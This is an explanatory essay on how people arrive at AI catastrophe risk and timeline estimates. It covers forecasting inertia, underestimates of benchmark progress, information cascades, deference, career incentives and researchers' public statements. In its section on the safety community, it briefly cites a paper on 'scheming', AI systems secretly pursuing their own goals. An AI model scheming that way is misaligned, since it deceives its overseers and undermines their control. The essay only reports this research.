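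Defenders of the habit regard it as a reasoned standard of evidence. A convincing argument for danger is evidence only if people would be less likely to come up with one in a safe world. Clever people have argued persuasively for many conclusions about the future that turned out to be false. If false conclusions are almost as easy to argue for persuasively as true ones, a good abstract argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a researcher who hears one is right to keep her estimate. The defenders can also explain the survey result. Many researchers may never have formed a real credence about extinction, in which case the 10% is just what they wrote when asked for a number.

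Research on expertise gives this position some support. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists the conditions under which experts judge badly, and predicting the future of AI meets most of them: the problem is unique, experts disagree about it, and they get no feedback on their guesses.

However, the standard doesn't by itself justify a low estimate. The claim that engineers will fix each problem as it appears is also an untested argument about systems that don't exist. Someone who distrusts all such arguments is left with her starting estimate, so the dispute is then about what that estimate should be. It should be low if AI belongs with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity. But if a system that can outthink people has no real precedent, the record of those technologies is a poor guide, and she should be much less sure. Worried researchers can have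 the opposite habit of treating disaster as the default and trusting a long chain of reasoning more than it deserves. In either case, the sign of habit is a double standard, such as dismissing one side's arguments as speculation while accepting equally speculative ones from the other.

### Always twenty years away

People have long joked that AI is always twenty years away. If forecasters do keep repeating the same interval, they are ignoring what happens in between. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year. Among the 62 dated predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They called the expert clustering weak evidence of a preference for that range. They rejected another popular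 theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the pair had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded how each person had reached a prediction, for example from a model or from expert authority, and not whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' occupations:

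| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", though he called the data incredibly sparse. The groups no longer look alike, since people who work specifically on AGI chose that range twice as often as other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

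Armstrong and Sotala also found that the timelines in 15 failed predictions were spread much like those in the rest, and suspected that newer forecasts shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that only some predictions have had time to fail. By 2012, a 1990 prediction of "ten years" could have failed, but one of "fifty years" could not. Failed predictions will therefore tend to be short ones, whatever forecasters' habits are.

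Comparing early and late predictions directly is fairer and gives the joke some support. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions left after duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries were removed. Those made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. But most were made only a decade or two apart, and the six from before 1980 were noticeably more optimistic. By contrast, Donald Michie's early survey of 63 researchers had a median of fifty years, although it apparently offered no choices between twenty and fifty.

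Repeating the same estimate of the time until AGI can be rational. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI depends on a discovery that has about a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year. Her median is then twenty years away. If ten years pass without the discovery and she has learned nothing else, her median is still twenty years away, because each new year has the same chance as before. This would be a poor defence for someone whose estimate hasn't changed since 2015, because a great deal has happened in AI since then.

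### Underestimates of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared expert forecasts with what happened. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

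| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel made a similar error in late 2025. Its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. That meant solving five problems, because the set had only 15. A reader of the report pointed out that earlier models had between them already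 solved three, which makes the jump smaller than the percentages suggest.

A third forecast looked too low before the survey had ended. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR, which runs the test, added a model that had reached 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the predicted increase had therefore happened with over seven months of the year left.

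### Why an underestimate is not proof of inertia

Inertia means failing to revise an estimate when evidence arrives, so a single forecast that proves too low can't show it. The forecaster may have weighed everything she knew in 2022 correctly and still been surprised. The same general advance in language models may also have produced all four of the tournament results. If so, they are closer to one surprise than four. Experts had given it about a one in four chance, and events with that chance happen quite often. Superforecasters had given it about one in ten.

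Three successive misses in the same direction are more suspicious. A forecaster who learns from her errors should correct for them, so that her next forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. But the experts on the 2026 panel were not necessarily those who took part in 2022, and researchers need repeated forecasts from the same people to test properly for under-reaction, usually with a regression.

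Forecasters have also underestimated AI for reasons unrelated to habit. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 62%, but the result was 82%. Some respondents had mistakenly expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Even people who revise their forecasts promptly can misjudge companies in this way.

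Forecasters also do not underestimate everything. The median forecast in the same survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that an earlier group of forecasters had underestimated benchmark results but overestimated growth in computing power and research papers, with no bias overall. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament expected too much from green technology. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. If they had a general habit of expecting little change, it should have affected their hydrogen forecasts as well.

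A habit of expecting little change would have served the forecasters quite well. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't occur and quantities that move slowly. The rule did badly on AI benchmarks, but forecasters couldn't have known in advance which subjects would be exceptions.

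### When an estimate should stay the same

The median risk estimate in surveys of AI researchers has stayed at 5% through years of rapid progress. The strongest argument that this isn't inertia is that a rational person revises an estimate only in response to surprises. Suppose a researcher gave a 10% chance to catastrophe in 2020, and expected language models to be writing most of a software company's code by 2026 whether or not AI was dangerous. When they do, she learns nothing about the danger, so she should stay at 10%.

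Evidence can also cancel out. If unexpectedly fast progress has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of catastrophe, and unexpectedly good results in controlling AI systems have a ratio of one half, the combined ratio is 1. Two researchers who started with the same estimate would still agree six years later, even if one had studied both developments closely and the other had ignored the subject.

The first defence works only for people who expected the progress, and the written tournament forecasts show that many did not. Those who were surprised can still argue that faster progress is weak evidence about danger. The tournament gives them some support, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. But anyone who thinks that rapid progress makes catastrophe more likely, as the Institute's median expert does, should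 have raised their estimate at least a little after being surprised, unless they had also seen reassuring evidence.

The rise might be too small to notice. Based on the panel's medians, a person who raises her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 50% should raise her probability of catastrophe by 2100 only from 4% to 6%. If she rounds to the nearest 5%, she will write 5% both times.

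## Imitation and deference to other people's estimates

A researcher who has kept the same estimate for years may have taken it from someone else. Suppose a student thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% and hears her supervisor put it at 20%. She may learn from him, moving towards 20% because he has studied the subject for longer. She may conform, saying 20% in meetings to avoid looking naive while still believing 5%. Or she may copy him without knowing it, if he gives a technical argument for his figure and she thinks the argument persuaded her when she would have accepted almost any he gave.

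A student who hears her supervisor put the risk at 20% may give the same number because she learns from him, conforms to him, or copies him without noticing. Learning from him is reasonable to the extent that he is more likely to say 20% if the danger is real than if it is not. Conformity changes only what she says, at least at first. Unnoticed copying is the hardest of the three to correct, because she will tell other people that she worked the number out herself, and they will count her estimate as a second opinion.

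### Information cascades

People who learn from one another can all agree on something false, even if each reasons perfectly. Economists explain this with the information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and so stop revealing what they themselves know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on the idea, starting from a 1992 model by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

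Suppose that researchers announce, one after another, whether a new kind of AI is dangerous. Before any tests, both answers are equally likely. Each researcher runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. She hears all the earlier announcements but doesn't see the test results behind them.

Ann goes first and announces what her test showed. If Bob's test agrees with hers, he says the same. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out, and we can assume he goes with his own. Carol can therefore work out both results. If Ann and Bob both said "dangerous", the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of danger. If Carol's own test points to "safe", the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so she says "dangerous" whatever her test shows. Dave knows this, so he learns nothing from her announcement. He is then in the same position as Carol, so he also says "dangerous", and so does everyone after him.

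Ann and Bob are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, Carol decides as if she were first. A herd is therefore four times as likely to form around the right answer as the wrong one, so one herd in five is wrong. (In the version that Bikhchandani and his co-authors use, Bob tosses a coin when his evidence conflicts with Ann's, and two herds in seven are wrong.) The hundredth researcher may hear 99 people agree, but their announcements contain only as much information as two tests. If they had all published their test results instead, she could be almost certain of the answer.

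Nobody in the sequence has a reason to stop copying. A researcher who relied on her own test would be wrong one time in three, but by copying she is wrong only one time in five. Her copying hurts the people who come later, because they can't learn what her test showed.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the cascade model by paying people to guess, one after another, which of two urns balls were being drawn from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made copying rational.

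A respected first speaker can make a group less accurate. If Ann's test is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right two-thirds of the time, Bob should copy her even when his own test disagrees. Everybody then relies on Ann's test alone, and the group is wrong 30% of the time rather than 20%. This is a worry for any field where newcomers hear its most famous members' estimates before forming their own.

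Risk estimates are less prone to cascades than yes-or-no answers. If people report exact probabilities, each person's figure shifts a little with her private evidence, so the next person can work out what that evidence was. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades usually don't form when people can choose from a continuous range.

But people round their estimates. Someone at 10% who sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move to 11.8%, and she will probably still say 10%. Forming a view on AI catastrophe also takes weeks of reading, so most people have a good reason to borrow one. In a version of the model where each researcher has to pay for her test, the first may pay but the second never does, however cheap the test is, because her result could not outweigh the first researcher's announcement. Many of the decisions that follow from an estimate, such as whether to sign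 an open letter or change careers, are yes-or-no choices.

### Double counting

The researchers in the cascade knew that Carol and Dave were copying, but in ordinary life people often treat what they hear from several friends as independent evidence even when the friends all heard it from the same source. Economists call this correlation neglect.

Suppose you and five friends all started with a risk estimate of 2%, and each friend now tells you 10%. Going from 2% to 10% changes the odds from 1:49 to 1:9, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. If all five friends found different evidence, you should multiply your own odds by 5.4 five times, which brings you to about 99%. Your estimate ends up far above theirs because each of them has seen only a fifth of the evidence, and you now have all of it. If four of them copied the fifth, there is only one piece of evidence, and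 your estimate should be 10%.

| Separate pieces of evidence behind the five estimates | Estimate they justify |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |

Reassuring estimates work the same way. If everyone started at 20% and five friends now say 5%, your estimate should drop to about 0.01% if their evidence is independent, but only to 5% if they copied one another.

You also need to know a friend's starting estimate to tell whether her current one should raise or lower yours. A friend who started at 30% and now says 10% has seen evidence of safety, so her figure should lower your estimate, even if yours is already 2%.

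Few people multiply odds like this. Someone who hears 10% from five friends will probably just say 10%, but she will be too sure of the figure. Sam Clarke described this problem in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), a post on the forum of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among its main concerns. He suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them overconfident and lead groups of friends to converge on similar dates for no good reason. He thought discussions of p(doom) probably had the same problem.

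Double counting is worse than an ordinary cascade because it makes people too confident. In an ordinary cascade, Carol and Dave know that the herd's opinion rests on very little evidence, so a single published test result can break up the herd. In models where people treat every earlier choice as an independent judgement, they become more confident as the herd grows and may end up certain of something false, even if everyone reports exact probabilities.

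One person who replied to Clarke had asked over a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach a certain milestone soon. They said that many smart people they trusted expected it. When he asked a couple of those trusted people, they had also heard it from smart people, and the claim went back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen people's agreement was therefore about as much evidence as Hassabis's prediction alone, though his prediction was good evidence in this case, since the milestone arrived about a year later.

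### A survey of deference

In October 2022, Clarke asked users of the effective altruism forum and LessWrong, a related forum where many AI safety researchers post, whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the 91 responses, each of which could name up to three people. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast was then the best-known attempt to estimate timelines from computing power. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work.

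Clarke and his collaborators put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named all three may therefore have relied on one line of reasoning while believing she had three.

Anyone could take the survey, and the respondents were probably not typical even of the two forums. One reader suspected that people with their own views were more eager to respond because having such views is "cool", and another agreed that respondents might not admit, even to themselves, that they had none. If so, too many respondents named themselves. The first reader also guessed that some of the less popular people on the list deferred to the more popular ones. Both errors would make the community look more independent than it was.

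The survey didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each source, and they may have disagreed about how much checking makes a borrowed view one's own. It is a useful record of how one influential group formed its timelines in 2022, but it took place a month before ChatGPT came out, and respondents may name quite different people today.

### Social pressure among the worried and the sceptical

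People also repeat an estimate because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Neill, in *Cascade Effects*, distinguishes informational cascades, where people copy others to get the right answer, from reputational ones, where they copy to protect their standing. New evidence is less likely to end a reputational cascade, because another reason to doubt the group's view changes nothing for someone who already doubts it in private.

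There is testimony of such pressure among people worried about AI. In *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote that it is hard to think independently about alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human values, "without feeling like a fool". The same commenter told readers not to feel compelled to follow the movement's consensus and to volunteer to be the fool sometimes, so at least some members of the community openly resist the pressure. One comment doesn't show how many others feel it or how far it has moved their estimates.

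Academics worried about AI risk have felt pressure in the other direction. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A computer scientist with a high estimate in 2015 would have had good reason to keep it from her department, just as a sceptic at a safety organisation might have good reason to keep a low one private today.

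Groups can also move away from outsiders' opinions. Another reply to Clarke called this "anti-deference" and gave an imagined example in which people hear Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, argue that deep learning systems can't become AGI, and then expect AGI even sooner. This would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to make his argument if AGI were near, and it is hard to see why he would be.

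In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community from outside, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading papers on the community's forums. At each stage, she gets her arguments, her colleagues and her idea of what counts as a good forecast from the same community.

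When someone linked to the paper on a forum, people who replied complained about its dense abstract but did not dispute its thesis. Transformer's article offers more of a defence, along with much criticism. The article discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. It describes researchers who work, live with and date one another in a few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. It also quotes a paper on "scheming", the possibility that AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. That paper warns that a small, overlapping set of authors who are already worried may read too much into their results, as researchers did fifty years ago when they tried to teach language to apes.

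The defence of sharing research informally is that it is faster than academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time in AI. Colleagues who know one another can share a result in an afternoon. Another problem with academic review is that overworked reviewers increasingly leave the work to ChatGPT.

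None of this shows that the community's risk estimates are too high. Particle physicists also train together, read the same papers and form close personal ties, but an experiment can prove them all wrong, whereas nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. A hundred people who learned about AI risk from the same books and forums provide less evidence than a hundred people who formed their opinions independently, and the same is true of a hundred academics who learned from the same teachers that the subject was fringe.

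### Agreement among language models

Shared sources are also a problem with language models, because developers train them on overlapping text. Kauk questioned 241 models from 33 developers, yet the models' answers clustered around 10%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the AI researchers who had answered the same question.

A person who asks five chatbots and gets roughly 10% from each may not have five independent estimates, because the models may all reproduce the figure from the same published sources. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. If people then repeat the 10% in articles, and developers train new models on those articles, the figure could become more common even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

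Newer models agree more closely with each other. The standard deviation of their estimates was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones, though newer models did not give higher estimates. The newer models may agree more because they are getting closer to the truth, but it could just as easily be because they share more training data or because their developers use similar methods to shape their answers.

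More expensive AI models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. If the higher estimates come from better analysis of the danger, they are some evidence about it. But the more expensive models may just be reproducing more of the literature on AI risk, much of which was written by people who were worried.

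The other result comes from models that can spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer. More effort barely changed their best estimates, although at maximum effort the top of their uncertainty range rose by 2.7 points. This is some evidence that the models were repeating a familiar figure, since we would expect more reasoning to change the estimates if they were working out the risk. It isn't decisive, because more reasoning might also leave a well-reasoned estimate unchanged.

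As a better test, Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and asking them again. If their answers varied widely, the present agreement would be mostly copying. If their answers still clustered around 10%, the agreement would be stronger evidence, but even 241 such models might provide only as much evidence as a few independent opinions, because they would still have learned from the same human arguments.

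### Independent impressions and named sources

The usual remedy is for people to state their independent impression, the estimate they would give after setting aside what others believe. Michael Aird popularised the term in *Independent impressions* (2021), though the EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to blog discussions in 2008. An independent impression can take account of other people's reasons but not of the mere fact that they hold a view, so someone's impression can reflect an argument of Hinton's that they find persuasive, but not the fact that Hinton is worried.

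In the cascade model, if the first 21 researchers each write down what their own test showed before hearing anyone else, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a herd. Bikhchandani and his co-authors describe this as putting early decision-makers in "informational quarantines". They note that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not copy senior ones. An expert survey can do the same by collecting anonymous answers before showing anyone the others' reasons, as Saeri and colleagues did.

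*How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) proves that a sequence of people can avoid getting stuck on the wrong answer even if they only occasionally disregard the others and rely on their own information. Overconfident people can be useful for the same reason. Someone who trusts her own judgement too much is more likely to be wrong, but the people who listen to her at least learn what she knows.

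However, people who ignore those who are better informed make more mistakes. Suppose a newcomer's judgement is right two times in three and an expert's nine times in ten. If the newcomer relies on her own judgement, she will be wrong more than three times as often as if she had copied the expert. When they disagree, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that the expert is right. Aird therefore recommends keeping two estimates, an independent impression and an all-things-considered belief that also takes account of what other people think. The newcomer can share her independent impression, so that others learn something from her, and plan her career around her all-things-considered belief. She has to say which one she is giving, because a journalist who quotes her independent impression as her all-things-considered belief will mislead readers.

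Clarke's remedy is simpler, because it doesn't require people to have their own opinions. He suggests that they say where their number came from. One person might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model but hasn't checked its assumptions. Another might say that she defers to Cotra entirely, because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most. A listener can then tell that both are relying largely on the same model, and avoid counting it twice.

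Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, recommends something between deferring to others and working everything out yourself. He advises people to keep track of which steps of an argument they have checked and which they are taking on faith. For example, a researcher might have examined the case for fast progress herself but rely on a friend's judgment that powerful systems would be hard to control. If the friend changes his mind, she knows which part of her estimate to revisit.

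These habits are hard to keep. In the discussion of Clarke's post, one person found that independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs "bleed into each other over time". Another pointed out that the technical arguments people hear have already been filtered, since a friend who gives someone three reasons to expect AGI soon may not mention the reasons against. The listener can examine all three carefully and think she has reached her own view, while still deferring to her friend's choice of what to tell her.

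## Professional and financial incentives

Many of the best-known AI risk estimates come from people whose salary, shares or reputation could rise or fall with the answer. Their interest may change what they believe, or they may believe one thing and say another. It may also affect which arguments they pass on. Someone who gives three reasons to expect AGI soon, and none against, may simply find those three the most convincing, but may also work for an organisation that uses them to raise money.

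### What people believe and what they say

Motivated reasoning is thinking that leans towards a conclusion the thinker would like to reach. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can do this only when they find a justification that seems reasonable to them. A shareholder can't convince herself that a price rose when it fell, but whether people will keep control of a system nobody has built is a much more open question. An engineer with company shares can therefore find respectable arguments for a low risk estimate, and a safety researcher can find them for a high one.

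Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues measured the effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge would award and earned a bonus for a close guess. Plaintiffs still guessed much higher than defendants. Among pairs who read the documents before learning which side they were on, the gap was less than half as large, and 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the other pairs.

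The same may be true of AI researchers. Those who studied the arguments about catastrophe before taking a job at an AI company or a safety organisation had no professional stake in the conclusion at the time, whereas those who first met the arguments at work already had one. The estimates would be sincere in both cases, and both groups would probably describe them that way.

Strategic reporting means stating a number that differs from one's credence because the stated number brings some advantage. A listener can allow for this if she knows which way the speaker's interest runs. Suppose an engineer's career will suffer if she alarms people, so she would warn the public in 20% of the worlds where AI is dangerous and 2% of the worlds where it is safe. A campaigner has the opposite interest, and would reassure the public in 2% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones. Whenever either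 of them doesn't warn, they reassure. A listener who starts at 5% should respond like this:

| Speaker and statement | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer warns | 10 | 34% |
| Engineer reassures | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| Campaigner warns | 1.2 | 6.1% |
| Campaigner reassures | 0.1 | 0.5% |

The listener should revise her estimate a lot when people speak against their own interest and hardly at all when they speak in line with it. The figures are invented, and the engineer's row changes greatly if we have misjudged the engineer's interest. If the engineer's company also profits from the publicity, so that she would warn in 15% of the safe worlds, her warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 and raises the listener's estimate to 6.6%.

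### Who gains from which estimate

Nearly every group in the AI risk debate has something to gain from either a high or a low estimate, so it is harder than it looks to tell which one a group's interests favor.

| Group | Possible gain from low estimates | Possible gain from high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Lighter regulation, calmer customers | Publicity for a powerful product, a reputation for care, rules that small rivals can't afford |
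| Safety organisations | Access to companies and officials who dislike alarm | Donations, influence, a sense that the work matters |
| Academics | The respect of sceptical colleagues | Grants for safety research, press attention |
| Critics of the industry | Attention for present harms, readers who are tired of hype | A further reason to restrain the companies |
| Investors | Higher share prices if governments leave the industry alone | Higher share prices if buyers take danger as proof of power |

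Some people have much more at stake than others. An employee's shares in an AI company may be worth more than everything else she owns, whereas a professor who raises her estimate mostly risks some teasing and perhaps the loss of a grant. Incentives can also differ within a group. Executives preparing to sell shares in their company may want to avoid alarming investors, while the head of its safety team wants a bigger budget, which a higher risk estimate could help justify.

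### Stock analysts, drug trials and tobacco

Researchers have measured the effect of incentives on experts much better in other fields. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), followed about 12,000 stock analysts at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Analysts forecast company earnings, so Hong and Kubik could check the forecasts against the results and see who moved to a more prestigious firm. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up, but among equally accurate analysts, so were those who were more optimistic than their peers. When analysts covered companies whose shares their firm had helped to sell, their career prospects depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

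This is good evidence that employers rewarded optimism. It doesn't show whether the successful analysts believed their forecasts, and the firms may have preferred analysts who were naturally cheerful.

In medicine, the incentive usually comes from the study's sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed dozens of comparisons and found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as other studies. The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method. A sponsor can get the answer it wants from a careful study, for example by testing its drug against a weak competitor. AI developers and safety organisations have similar freedom when they choose which tests to run on a model.

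A closer parallel to AI risk is a case in which people read the same literature and disagreed about what it meant. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 75. These counts don't show whether the industry paid scientists to change their minds or looked for scientists who already agreed with it.

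Some of this doesn't carry over to AI. An analyst finds out within months whether he was right, and Hong and Kubik showed that accuracy still helped his career, which limited how far his employer's wishes could pull his forecasts. Nobody will score a probability of extinction by 2100 in time to affect a career, so incentives have more room to influence it. But while a brokerage earned commissions when its analysts recommended shares, and a cigarette company knew which conclusion it wanted, an AI company might want the public to hear either 1% or 20%. The studies justify suspicion of interested experts, but we can't use them to correct an AI researcher's estimate, or even to decide whether to move it up or down.

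### Interviews with 25 researchers

The simplest financial theory is that people who earn their living by building AI will see less danger in it than people who don't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides a rough check. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviews covered the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until the process no longer needs people.

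Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical about explosive progress. Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the least concerned were largely academics. So the company researchers, who had the largest financial stake in AI, were if anything more worried than the academics.

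The participants explained the difference by another kind of incentive. One company researcher said that in universities "you can't talk about this" without risking your funding. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject might be taken for crackpots, and a professor described a culture in which anyone who doesn't criticise is assumed not to know enough. Sceptics argued that the companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will soon do, because they depend on investors. This would explain high expectations of progress, but not why the same people call that progress dangerous, unless danger also appeals to investors.

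Better information, rather than incentives, may explain why company staff are more confident than academics, since staff use models before the public does. A researcher who had left one of the companies told Field and colleagues that people inside them remember the earlier arguments against rapid progress and have seen those arguments turn out to be false. He may be right, but this advantage is temporary. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, after which any academic could use it. If company staff are more confident because of what they have seen, academics should catch up a few months later. If the gap persists for years, incentives could explain it, but so could believers leaving universities for the companies, which several participants mentioned.

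Later events slightly support the information explanation. Within a year, according to a commentary on NDTV, AI companies were reporting early signs that their models were helping to build better successors. Those reports would be stronger evidence if they came from someone other than the companies.

We can't conclude much from 25 interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. The lead author alone developed the categories for sorting what people said, and a programme that trains AI safety researchers funded the study. The split between company researchers and academics also had exceptions. One company researcher expected gradual, visible change, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

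Because all of these people spoke anonymously, they had less to lose than employees who speak under their own names, and little reason to misstate their views strategically.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

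Unusually, the incentive here was written into a contract. Former employees could praise OpenAI freely but might pay heavily for criticising it, so their public statements would have leaned towards reassurance even if their private views were evenly divided. An outsider who heard few complaints from former staff in 2023 could not safely conclude that they had little to complain about, because they may have signed away the right to criticise the company.

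The terms covered criticism of the company, however, which isn't the same as a risk estimate. A former employee who signed could perhaps have said that AI had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, as long as she didn't blame OpenAI. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that he put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, but he had never signed the terms, so his figure can't show how much they kept signers from saying.

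### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* gives the passage in full.

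Coxon was describing executives who strategically make public statements that are calmer than their private beliefs. If he is right, we should assume their published risk estimates are lower than the ones they actually hold. But he named nobody and gave no private figures. People can also exaggerate the risk in private, when they are among frightened colleagues.

Money doesn't seem to explain his own warning. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up such a large sum is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right. He had spent little time at Anthropic, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise on safety to keep up with competitors.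 He worried that it would have to later.

Within about an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His claim differed slightly from Coxon's, which gave no probability and had a deadline of 2030 rather than 2036.

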